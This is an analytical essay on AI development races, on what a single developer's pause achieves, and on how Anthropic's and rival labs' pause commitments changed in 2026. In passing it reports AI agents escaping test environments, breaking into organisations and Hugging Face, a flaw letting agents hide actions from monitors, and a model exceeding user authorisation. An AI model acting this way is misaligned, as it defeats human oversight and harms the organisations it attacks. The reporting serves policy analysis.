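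This part of the paper assumes that hidden models produce neither profit nor danger until release. Both assumptions are doubtful. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test environment. Developers also use unreleased models to help build the next ones, so a secret lead could grow by itself, which would make cheating more tempting than these figures suggest.

A developer could shorten the delay by revealing its internal progress before release. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, this information deters a breakaway because it allows a rival to respond. Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that teams may take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are, but teams in that model choose a level of safety once and can never respond to what a rival does. They can use the information to judge whether cutting corners would win the race, with no risk that a rival will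 punish them in a later round.

The earlier result also depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep safety as the only choice but let luck affect the outcome. In their model of two states, a parameter called decisiveness sets how much a lead improves the chance of winning. When decisiveness is 1, a state with a lead of one unit has a 73% chance of winning, and when it is 5, the same lead gives a chance of over 99%.

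When both states learn each other's capability, they compete less if they are far apart and cut safety sharply if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. They also give a case in which ignorance helped drive a race. The American government did not know how far Germany had got with an atomic bomb, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

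Openness should therefore help AI developers as long as they can respond to one another's models. If they came to believe that the next model would decide the race for good, learning that a rival was equally advanced could make them more reckless.

Even when rivals have time to respond, faster information doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent and ends the danger at once, but each firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. Each also suspects its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

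At a slightly higher level of trust, faster news can either help or hinder restraint. In one example, each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at about 8%. If news takes more than about 2.3 years on average, the firms can stop together on a common date. If it travels somewhat faster, they cannot, because each would rather race a little longer and check that the other has really stopped. The firms can stop again only when the average delay falls below about 0.6 years, because going first is worthwhile if a rational rival will soon notice and follow. Such slight trust is enough because the hazard in this example is 1 a year, or a 63% chance of disaster within twelve months. The example still gives developers reason to doubt that a little more transparency must be better than none.

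### More firms, and firms that disagree

The central model has two firms, but at least five American companies are at or near the frontier. *Racing to Ruin* argues that tacit restraint can hold among any number of perfectly informed firms, because each firm that stops knows that the others will see it stop and that the last one still racing will also prefer to stop. But each additional firm might be hidden, mistaken or unwilling to stop.

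New entrants could also undermine restraint. While a leader waits for one follower to catch up, another could appear, and restraint would survive only if each newcomer also slowed down at the threshold. Since waiting gives newcomers time to arrive, a long period of pacing may be harder to maintain than in the two-firm model.

Developers behind the leader may also be dangerous. Four developers disclosed break-ins between July and September, and these cannot all have come from the leader. If followers can cause disasters, a strategy of racing until they draw level is much less attractive. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous when the eventual loser has more influence on safety. Fudenberg and Koh suspect that when several firms near the frontier all add to the danger, a firm that stops may encourage its rivals to race for longer, because its exit makes racing safer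 for them.

Followers do not always race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. In the model, if the trailing state is weak, or if the two are only moderately hostile, the trailing state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

The argument that rivals will hold back because they want to survive works only if a disaster would ruin both firms. Many of the accidents that developers worry about would mainly hurt the company that caused them. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which gives language models the same race game that Fernández Domingos and Han gave to people, keeps the rule that only winners can suffer a setback. Under that rule, one company's recklessness does not threaten the others' profits and may even remove a competitor. A company in such a race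 has a reason to limit its own risk, but much less reason to worry about the risks its rivals take.

Safety progress may not be steady either. If g fell from 0.5 to 0.25 in the worked example, the lower cutoff would rise from 0.1 to 0.15, and some firms that had been pacing would start to race. Faster safety work has the opposite effect, so a breakthrough that helped everyone could make restraint easier without negotiation. But the threshold moves at a fixed speed in the model, whatever the firms do. In reality, developers do much of the safety work themselves, and a company that paused training could move its researchers and computing power to safety.

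The hardest assumption to defend is that both firms know where the threshold is and agree on the hazard above it. Suppose one believes the hazard is 0.05 and the other 0.2. The optimist values racing at 6.7 and will not pace. The worried firm would much rather pace, but if it expects its rival to race regardless, its best reply is to race too. If it thought the hazard was 0.3, it would slow down while ahead, but once the optimist had passed it and crossed the threshold, its restraint would no longer reduce the danger to either firm.

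## How much does one developer's pause change?

The frontier is the highest capability any developer has reached. If rivals carry on exactly as before, a pause by the leading developer delays the frontier by the length of the pause or the length of the lead, whichever is shorter. A pause by any other developer doesn't delay it.

Suppose the leading developer is seven weeks ahead. If it pauses for two weeks, it is still five weeks ahead when it restarts, and every later advance comes two weeks late. If it pauses for six months, the runner-up catches up after seven weeks and then takes the lead. The other 19 weeks don't delay the frontier any further and leave the former leader 19 weeks behind. Anthropic's safety framework follows similar logic, since the company no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead.

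When several developers pause together, L becomes their lead over the best developer that keeps going. Each close rival that joins can therefore lengthen the delay.

### Measuring the lead

The seven-week figure is based on data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, on which the top two models stood at 167 and 165 in September 2026. Epoch AI reports that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gap of 2 points is 2/14 of a year, or a little over seven weeks.

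This estimate is rough. Epoch AI gives o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, a score of 147, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. At 14 points a year, that interval spans nearly twelve weeks of progress. If the scores of September 2026 are about as uncertain, the leader may have been several months ahead or not ahead at all. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new method that gives Epoch AI better-founded estimates of this uncertainty.

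The same gap also represents less time when the frontier moves faster. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 by 11 November. That is a rise of 7 points in about ten weeks. One model can't establish a new trend, but at that speed a lead of 2 points would last only about three weeks.

A more basic problem is that the index covers released models, while a pause in training affects models that nobody outside the company has seen. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the September leader, was in internal testing on 7 August, almost four weeks before the first customers got it. In late October, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon with benchmark results but gave the public no access, a habit that Mowshowitz's *AI #192* mocked.

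These hidden weeks would cancel out if every developer took equally long to release a finished model. But a company that tests for longer than the others looks further behind than it really is, and one that rushes its models out looks further ahead. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from the public, so the model could not add to the company's lead in released models, however capable it was.

### How often first place changes hands

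On Epoch AI's index, Google took first place from OpenAI on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI took it back sixteen days later. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by 23 October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. On those figures, a pause by OpenAI or Anthropic alone would not have delayed the frontier. If both had paused, the delay would have been at most their joint lead over Google, about four weeks if the top score was still 167. Anthropic held the record alone less than three weeks after 23 October.

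The order of the leading models depends on who measures them. In September, Epoch AI ranked GPT-6 Astra first, while Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs a rival index, had it tied with Claude Fable 5.1. Gemini 4 Carbon topped a new version of the Artificial Analysis index in October. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 passed Gemini 4 Carbon in November with a score of 65. Three companies had held or shared first place in little more than two months.

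By early December, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz called it the latest frontier model and judged it intelligent but a step back in many kinds of usefulness, and continued to work mostly with Claude Opus 5.5. When the lead changes this often, a developer can hardly know whether its own pause will delay progress at the frontier.

Open-weight models are further behind. In October, the best of them scored about the same on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six or seven months earlier, according to Mantell and Stewart. If every developer of closed models paused and open-weight developers kept their pace, the pause could delay the frontier in hacking by about half a year at most. This estimate covers only cybersecurity, so the delay in other fields could be longer or shorter.

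A model can also now be dangerous even when it is half a year behind the frontier. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser at a cost of about $1,000 each. The model derived the exploits from security patches that had not yet reached users.

Chinese developers might find it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI. If the American companies stopped for a year, a Chinese developer might draw level within months and then advance more slowly than the American companies would have. In that case, the formula would understate the delay.

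### How a pause might change the race

The formula assumes that nobody reacts to the pause. If rivals slowed to three-quarters of their usual speed, they would need more than nine weeks to close a seven-week lead, and a long pause would delay the frontier by at least that much. If they sped up by a quarter, they would close the gap in under six weeks. A pause could therefore delay the frontier by more or less than the formula implies, depending on its indirect effects, most of which could plausibly either increase or reduce the delay.

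If the leading developer pauses, its rivals may feel less pressure and could test for longer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect this if the leader's commitment is convincing. But Roussel and colleagues show that a follower may see the pause as a chance to overtake. There is little direct evidence of either reaction. Remarks by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, suggest that a company feels the pressure even during its own pause. On the day OpenAI announced that it had stopped some of its training, he told reporters of an "incredible feeling of urgency" to advance and to prepare for similar development elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

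A pause might also leave rivals with less to copy. A new model shows them what is possible, and they can train their own models on its answers, which is called distillation. Developers try to prevent this. In October, under the heading "Massive Fraudulent Distillation", Mowshowitz noted that a flaw had been repaired in the interface through which outside programs use OpenAI's models. How much of rivals' progress comes from copying is unknown, but if it is a large part, withholding a release should slow them down. A pause in training has a weaker and later effect, because the company's existing models stay on sale.

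The best evidence concerns the time a pause gives a developer for safety work. During its pause in September, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own systems that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI then repaired these weaknesses. Others also benefited, because one flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool that popular web software uses.

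But OpenAI says it had already hardened the same environments during its August pause, attacked them to look for weaknesses and extended its monitoring. About a month later, a research model still found a configuration error and got limited internet access. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

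A few weeks were evidently enough to find and repair many of the faults in containment. It is less clear that a few weeks can do as much for alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. Some of that work also depends on using the models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how staff trying a model built for long tasks found failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and then restored limited access. If it had paused before anyone used the model, it would have prevented the harm but would not have discovered the failures.

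Pausing can also signal danger, and it is more convincing than an essay because the company has to give something up. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the August pause as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. Within a month, Amodei and Altman had both said publicly that the frontier needed pacing. But they had also just seen agents attack Hugging Face, and Amodei cited that attack. The signal can also backfire, because a company that stops when its model may be dangerously good at hacking shows everyone else that such a model can be built.

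A developer that pauses probably loses revenue and may lose staff. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure. A company can limit the loss by selling a model to only a few customers, as OpenAI did in November when it restricted GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. Researchers who want to train the largest models might leave a company that pauses repeatedly, while others might join because of its caution, as Amodei says some recruits did. The pauses of 2026 offer little evidence about the effects on revenue or staffing. Heavy losses of either would shrink the company's lead and so reduce what its next pause could achieve.

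A developer that falls behind may also lose influence over the industry and its rules. OpenAI shows no obvious sign of this, as it was still proposing industry-wide measures in late November, after two pauses and a shelved model. But each pause in its most advanced training lasted days or weeks, and a company that had fallen 19 weeks behind might have less influence.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused in August because of the Hugging Face attack and early test results suggesting that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks, and trained and tested smaller models while its largest planned run was on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. Many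 other jobs involving Astra stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to safer systems, starting with safety research.

OpenAI had committed in the framework to pausing development at the Critical level, Fortune reported, so it was partly keeping an earlier promise. If OpenAI was the leader at the time, its two-week pause could have delayed the frontier by two weeks at most. Rivals kept releasing models, SpaceXAI with Grok 4.6 on 12 August and Anthropic with Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 9to5Mac reported.

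Anthropic came closest to following OpenAI's example. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it disclosed that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, simulated settings where models practise tasks, for several weeks. But its own models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, which was reason enough to take these steps without OpenAI's example. The pause was also narrow enough for Anthropic to release Claude Fable 5.1 the day after the post. OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra two days later.

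Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in mid-September that his company had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. According to ETV Bharat, he also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. He presented the delay as proof that companies can manage their own risks, so it is poor evidence that Meta was following anyone else's example. ETV Bharat did not report how long the delay lasted or give any sign that Meta had stopped training. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 a week after Zuckerberg's statement, and Meta released another model, Muse Wonder, in October.

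OpenAI's second pause was shorter but broader. It began on 20 September, when the research model reached the internet, and covered reinforcement learning and internal use of the company's frontier models. OpenAI resumed both on 1 October, after 11 days, but did not say so publicly until 23 October. During those three weeks, a rival that wanted to pause for as long as OpenAI did would have had to guess whether OpenAI had resumed.

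No other frontier developer appears to have stopped training in response. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on the third day of the pause, and by late October it shared first place with GPT-6 Astra on Epoch AI's index. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day before OpenAI resumed. Mowshowitz's *AI #190* covered the arrival of Argon and Muse Wonder in mid-October.

A company can't train a frontier model in 11 days, so the models that these rivals released in September and October resulted from decisions made before OpenAI stopped. If a rival changed its training in response to the pause, the effect would show up in its releases only months later. At most, the launches show that rivals were unwilling to hold back models that were already finished or nearly so, not that they ignored the pause or took advantage of it.

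During the same pause, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what users had authorised it to do. The decision applied to one release, and OpenAI still released a sister model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in October. Its next frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). Customers therefore waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a new flagship, depending on when in October the shelved model would have appeared.

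In the meantime, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic took sole first place with Claude Fable 5.2. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have kept OpenAI level with its competitors. But the case suggests that a developer can withhold a finished model and return to or near the frontier within weeks if it keeps training the next one.

In all these cases, the company was responding to its own accident or test results. A rival without the same fault had no obvious reason to stop, so its failure to follow is weak evidence of what it would do if a leader paused over a danger they all shared. The steps that look similar, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic in August, came just after several companies had discovered break-ins by their own models. Each could have acted without knowing what the others were doing.

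Anthropic's six-week delay of its next pretraining run is a better test. It is longer than the others, and Amodei announced it alongside his proposals for legislation. It is also nearly as long as the lead that the September figures implied, so it could in principle delay the frontier by more than a month even if rivals do not react. It will be well into 2027 before rivals' products show whether they have slowed down or sped up.

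Outsiders could find out sooner if developers published measurements of models they had not yet released. In November, OpenAI disclosed how the perplexity of its base models had changed over time and proposed that others do the same as a way of pacing the field, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better, and a developer can calculate it as soon as pretraining ends. The figures would be hard to compare between companies that test on different texts, and they would miss progress in reinforcement learning, the stage that OpenAI paused both times. But each company's figures over time could show whether its pretraining slowed in the months after a rival paused.

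## Why did developers make their pause commitments depend on rivals?

In September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of causing a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, it would have to pause until the safeguards caught up, even if its rivals carried on. This promise was the core of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework (a published policy that ties levels of capability to required safeguards). Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with the promise, but on 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with promises that mostly depend on what other developers do.

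### Why Anthropic gave up the original promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a collective action problem. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others went ahead with weak ones, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

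Anthropic therefore drew up two lists for each dangerous capability. The first contains what it plans to do regardless of other companies. The second contains recommendations for every frontier developer, and Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The two lists differ most for the most capable models. If a model could help people with basic scientific training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its industry-wide recommendations anyway. If a model could automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic recommends that its developer be able to protect it even from thieves backed by leading states. This would probably require the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a think tank. Anthropic also recommends controls that would stop even the company's chief executive from misusing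 the model. Anthropic's own plans include ambitious security research, complete logs of its AI development and systematic tests of alignment, but it doesn't guarantee that AI this advanced will be safe.

The change came just as the old rules were becoming hard to apply. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, roughly the ability to automate entry-level AI research. But it said that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to set out the risks from misaligned models and explain how it had reduced them. The timing fits both a sceptical explanation, that Anthropic removed a limit shortly before it applied, and a more innocent one, that the company had found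 it could not tell when it had reached the limit.

Anthropic's original promise was not absolute either. Its 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In 2024, Anthropic added a footnote saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection. Version 3.0 overstates its contrast with the earlier policy by describing the earlier commitment as made without regard to other developers.

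Anthropic had also relaxed some of the details. A developer that writes its own requirements can always change them to avoid breaking its promise. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. In May 2025, it decided that its security standard for the models of the time did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders.

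### When would Anthropic still delay?

Anthropic had revised the new policy four times by July. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 8 July 2026, lists three situations in which rivals affect what Anthropic must do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes its lead is significant |
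| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make such an argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection | Yes, until it does so |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The first situation requires clear evidence that nobody else is close. The lead changed too often in the autumn of 2026 for Anthropic to have had such evidence. It may have come closer to having it in the spring. Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably given up much of a several-month lead. But Anthropic did not consider any of its models "highly capable" at the time.

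Even then, Anthropic's duty to delay lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The company does not define a significant lead in weeks or months, and it judges for itself whether it has one.

The second situation requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there are four, and each independently has a 90% chance of being careful, the chance that all four are careful is only 66%. A single careless competitor releases Anthropic from the duty, and so does a lack of strong evidence about any one competitor.

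Anthropic said it was preparing for a situation between these two, in which several developers are close together in the race and at least one is careless. In that case, its policy doesn't require it to delay anything.

Anthropic can still choose to pause. Version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from April 2026, adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table does not cover. By late October, it had chosen to delay its next pretraining run. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the delay. The company will extend the delay if safety work has not progressed enough by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.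 The delay is close to what the 2023 promise would have required, except that this time nobody could have held Anthropic to it.

### Has Anthropic built a "highly capable" model?

A model counts as highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Version 3.0 set this at the point where a model could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In April, Anthropic said the threshold would be met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because AI was doing much of the research. If more computing power and better algorithms normally made training nine times more powerful in a year, doubling the speed would make it 81 times more powerful.

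In July, Anthropic narrowed the second route to exclude cases in which AI greatly sped up research but overall progress stayed steady or slowed. It explained that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and admitted that this had proved difficult to define.

On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed.

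Five days after METR's review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had published a safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 in which it judged, with uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. The statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of Anthropic's research.

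The first row of the table also covers models that Anthropic will "imminently develop", so the November announcement may meet half of that row's condition. The other half requires clear evidence that no competitor is close, which is still missing.

### What replaced the promise

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. It calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, and says it will try not to weaken goals merely because it cannot reach them. One goal was to become better at bypassing its own chemical and biological weapons filters than all the outsiders it pays to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Public goals can push a company to fund safety work that would otherwise lose out to commercial projects. But Anthropic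 both sets the goals and judges whether it has met them, and missing one does not stop a training run.

Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In each one, it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and acknowledge when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the danger from other companies' models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, divides its case on misalignment into eight claims and includes Claude's review of the assessment. That review deserves caution, since Anthropic warns in its own recommendations that advanced AI systems might manipulate the evidence about their safety.

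Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally decide whether the risk is acceptable. If the company's case for continuing relies heavily on the risks that other developers pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors, must both approve the report. If Anthropic also judges the industry's overall risk to be high, it must compare itself with its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. These rules make it harder for the company to make a dangerous decision quietly, but the board and the trust can still approve one.

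Outside review is mandatory only if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. Since April, the trust has also been able to request a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish criticism but cannot block a model. Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days of receiving the report, so their comments may arrive after the decision they are reviewing.

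METR's review shows how this can work. It appeared more than two months after the August report, and Anthropic released several models in between. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's post, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic removed some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions from its accompanying study of AI research at the company. Even so, METR publicly contradicted Anthropic on an important point. It is unknown whether this contributed to the company's announcement five days later.

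Employees may be a stronger check, because they can see more and can refuse to do the work. At least 200 Anthropic employees receive unredacted Risk Reports, and staff can report breaches anonymously. Until July, the company promised the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. An outside reviewer also checks each year whether Anthropic has followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe.

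### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat their rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so these conditions may not last.

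Under these rules, OpenAI must keep its safeguards until it can show that a rival is careless, while Anthropic has to delay only if it has evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. Developers usually know little about one another's precautions, so this difference could matter more than any of the detailed conditions.

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its safeguards would protect society effectively only if all relevant developers provided similar protection, and that its decision to adopt them might depend on whether others did. This leaves it with more discretion than OpenAI, because it attached no comparable list of conditions.

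An older promise, in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, treated rivals very differently. OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, would become a race with no time for precautions. It promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

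Under OpenAI's Charter, a careful rival's success is a reason to stop competing, whereas under the newer frameworks a careless rival is a reason to relax safeguards or carry on. In terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, OpenAI promised to set enmity aside and accept another team's victory. But OpenAI would decide which projects were careful enough to deserve its help, and it might never find one if it trusted its own safety work more than anyone else's.

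### Was Anthropic right to drop the promise?

One argument for dropping the promise to pause alone is that a promise nobody would keep misleads the people who rely on it. If Anthropic would never have stopped for a year while less careful companies overtook it, governments had less protection than they thought, and may have seen less need to pass laws. By saying openly that it would not pause alone, Anthropic at least let governments know that they could not rely on it to do so.

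The reply is that a promise makes a company more likely to stop, because its directors would have to break their word in public to continue, and some would refuse. OpenAI's pause in August offers some support for this, since the company was partly keeping an earlier promise. But the Hugging Face attack had also given it a reason to stop, and a two-week pause does not show that a company would keep a promise to stop for a year.

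Anthropic argues that stopping alone could put less careful companies in front. That is a serious risk in a long pause, but one developer's safeguards can still matter when its rivals have poor ones. Suppose three developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 5.9%. A fourth such developer raises it to 7.8%, an increase of 1.9 percentage points, which is almost the 2 points it would add if it were the only developer. The fourth adds much less only if the dangers overlap, for example if a terrorist whom one company's model refused could get the same help from another's.

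Anthropic could also have kept a smaller unconditional promise, such as to pause for six weeks whenever its safeguards fell short. It later decided to delay pretraining for about that long, which suggests that it could have managed such a pause.

Another objection is that people had relied on the original promise. According to Amodei, many employees joined because of a responsible practice Anthropic was known for, and the commitment to stop if necessary could well have been one. Anthropic can answer that it always described the policy as a living document and published every change. But an employee who chose the company because it had promised to stop might reasonably have expected it to change the details and keep the promise.

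Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's approach to AI legislation, listed the loss of the unilateral commitments among his reasons to doubt the company. Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions, including the delay of Mythos and the refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these decisions were expensive for Anthropic, though he thinks other legitimate considerations compelled several of them. The decisions are evidence that the company will sometimes give up revenue for its principles, but they cannot guarantee that it will do so when it stands to lose much more, which is the critics' concern.

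Critics also argue that a promise that gives way to competition fails exactly when people need it. The gap in Anthropic's table supports them, because the duty to delay disappears when a careless rival is close behind. A defender can reply that a company might break an unconditional promise in the same circumstances, while a conditional one gives rivals a reason to prove that they are careful. This reply is stronger with two developers than with five, because a company that proves it is careful cannot bring Anthropic's duty into force if another company refuses to do the same.

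Dropping the promise may also have weakened the pressure on others. People could once have asked rivals why they would not match Anthropic, but rivals can now quote its explanation of why no company should have to. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a convincing commitment to caution slows competitors down, so withdrawing one could speed them up. Anthropic says that separating its own plans from its recommendations lets it ask more of the whole industry than it could promise alone. That might lead to better rules if governments act on the recommendations, but a company gives up much less by making a recommendation than by making a commitment, so a recommendation is weaker evidence that it means what it says.

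Amodei made one unconditional statement in November, that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe safe AI was impossible. This is a much higher bar for stopping than the 2023 promise, which applied whenever the necessary safeguards were not ready.

Anthropic may change the policy again. It does not currently expect that Claude could safely design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight, and it is considering an update to keep humans in control of that process, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. The company also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). That framework may only advise governments, without limiting what Anthropic itself can do.

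## What can a developer achieve by staying in the race?

Anthropic says it would lose influence over AI if it paused alone. In June 2026 it argued that such a pause would change who leads the field without starting the wider deliberation that a slowdown needs (Quartz, 2026). This is a good reason to keep racing only if the company can do something as a leading developer that it could not do from outside the race.

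The case for staying rests on the claim that developers' choices determine how dangerous AI is. In his November essay, Amodei rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. Many companies can build powerful AI, so whether a model helps a terrorist or escapes control depends on how its developer trains and tests it, and on whether the developer will withhold it when something looks wrong. A careful company can make its own models safer and perhaps lead others to do the same. In September, Amodei called this a middle way between not building AI, which would deny people its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, and building it too fast, which would be reckless. He wants a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety.

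Mowshowitz complains that Amodei barely argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The objection matters because the case for staying in the race depends on care making a large difference. If nobody could make the most advanced systems safe, a careful developer would cause the same disaster as a careless one.

### Learning from the most capable models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that staying in the race helps a developer do safety research. The most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody will also need one to prove it. Anthropic added that renting access to another company's model was not enough, because researchers who want to look inside a model or retrain it have to develop their own.

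This argument has weakened since 2023. Anyone can examine and retrain an open-weight model, and in October 2026 the best of these were only six or seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity. Outside evaluators with employee-like access could also study the newest closed models. Amodei describes current models as an almost endless gold mine of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. If so, a developer could spend a year or two studying the models it already has. The research argument is therefore a good reason to have a frontier model, but a much weaker reason to build the next one quickly. Anthropic can reply that somebody has to keep checking safety methods on larger models because they may work differently there, but that doesn't settle how fast models should grow.

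### Showing that safeguards are affordable

Anthropic's best example is its defence against chemical and biological weapons. In May 2025 it activated safeguards that include classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic says it could do this alone at a reasonable cost, and that some other companies have since introduced similar filters. Once one company runs such filters, its rivals can hardly call them impractical.

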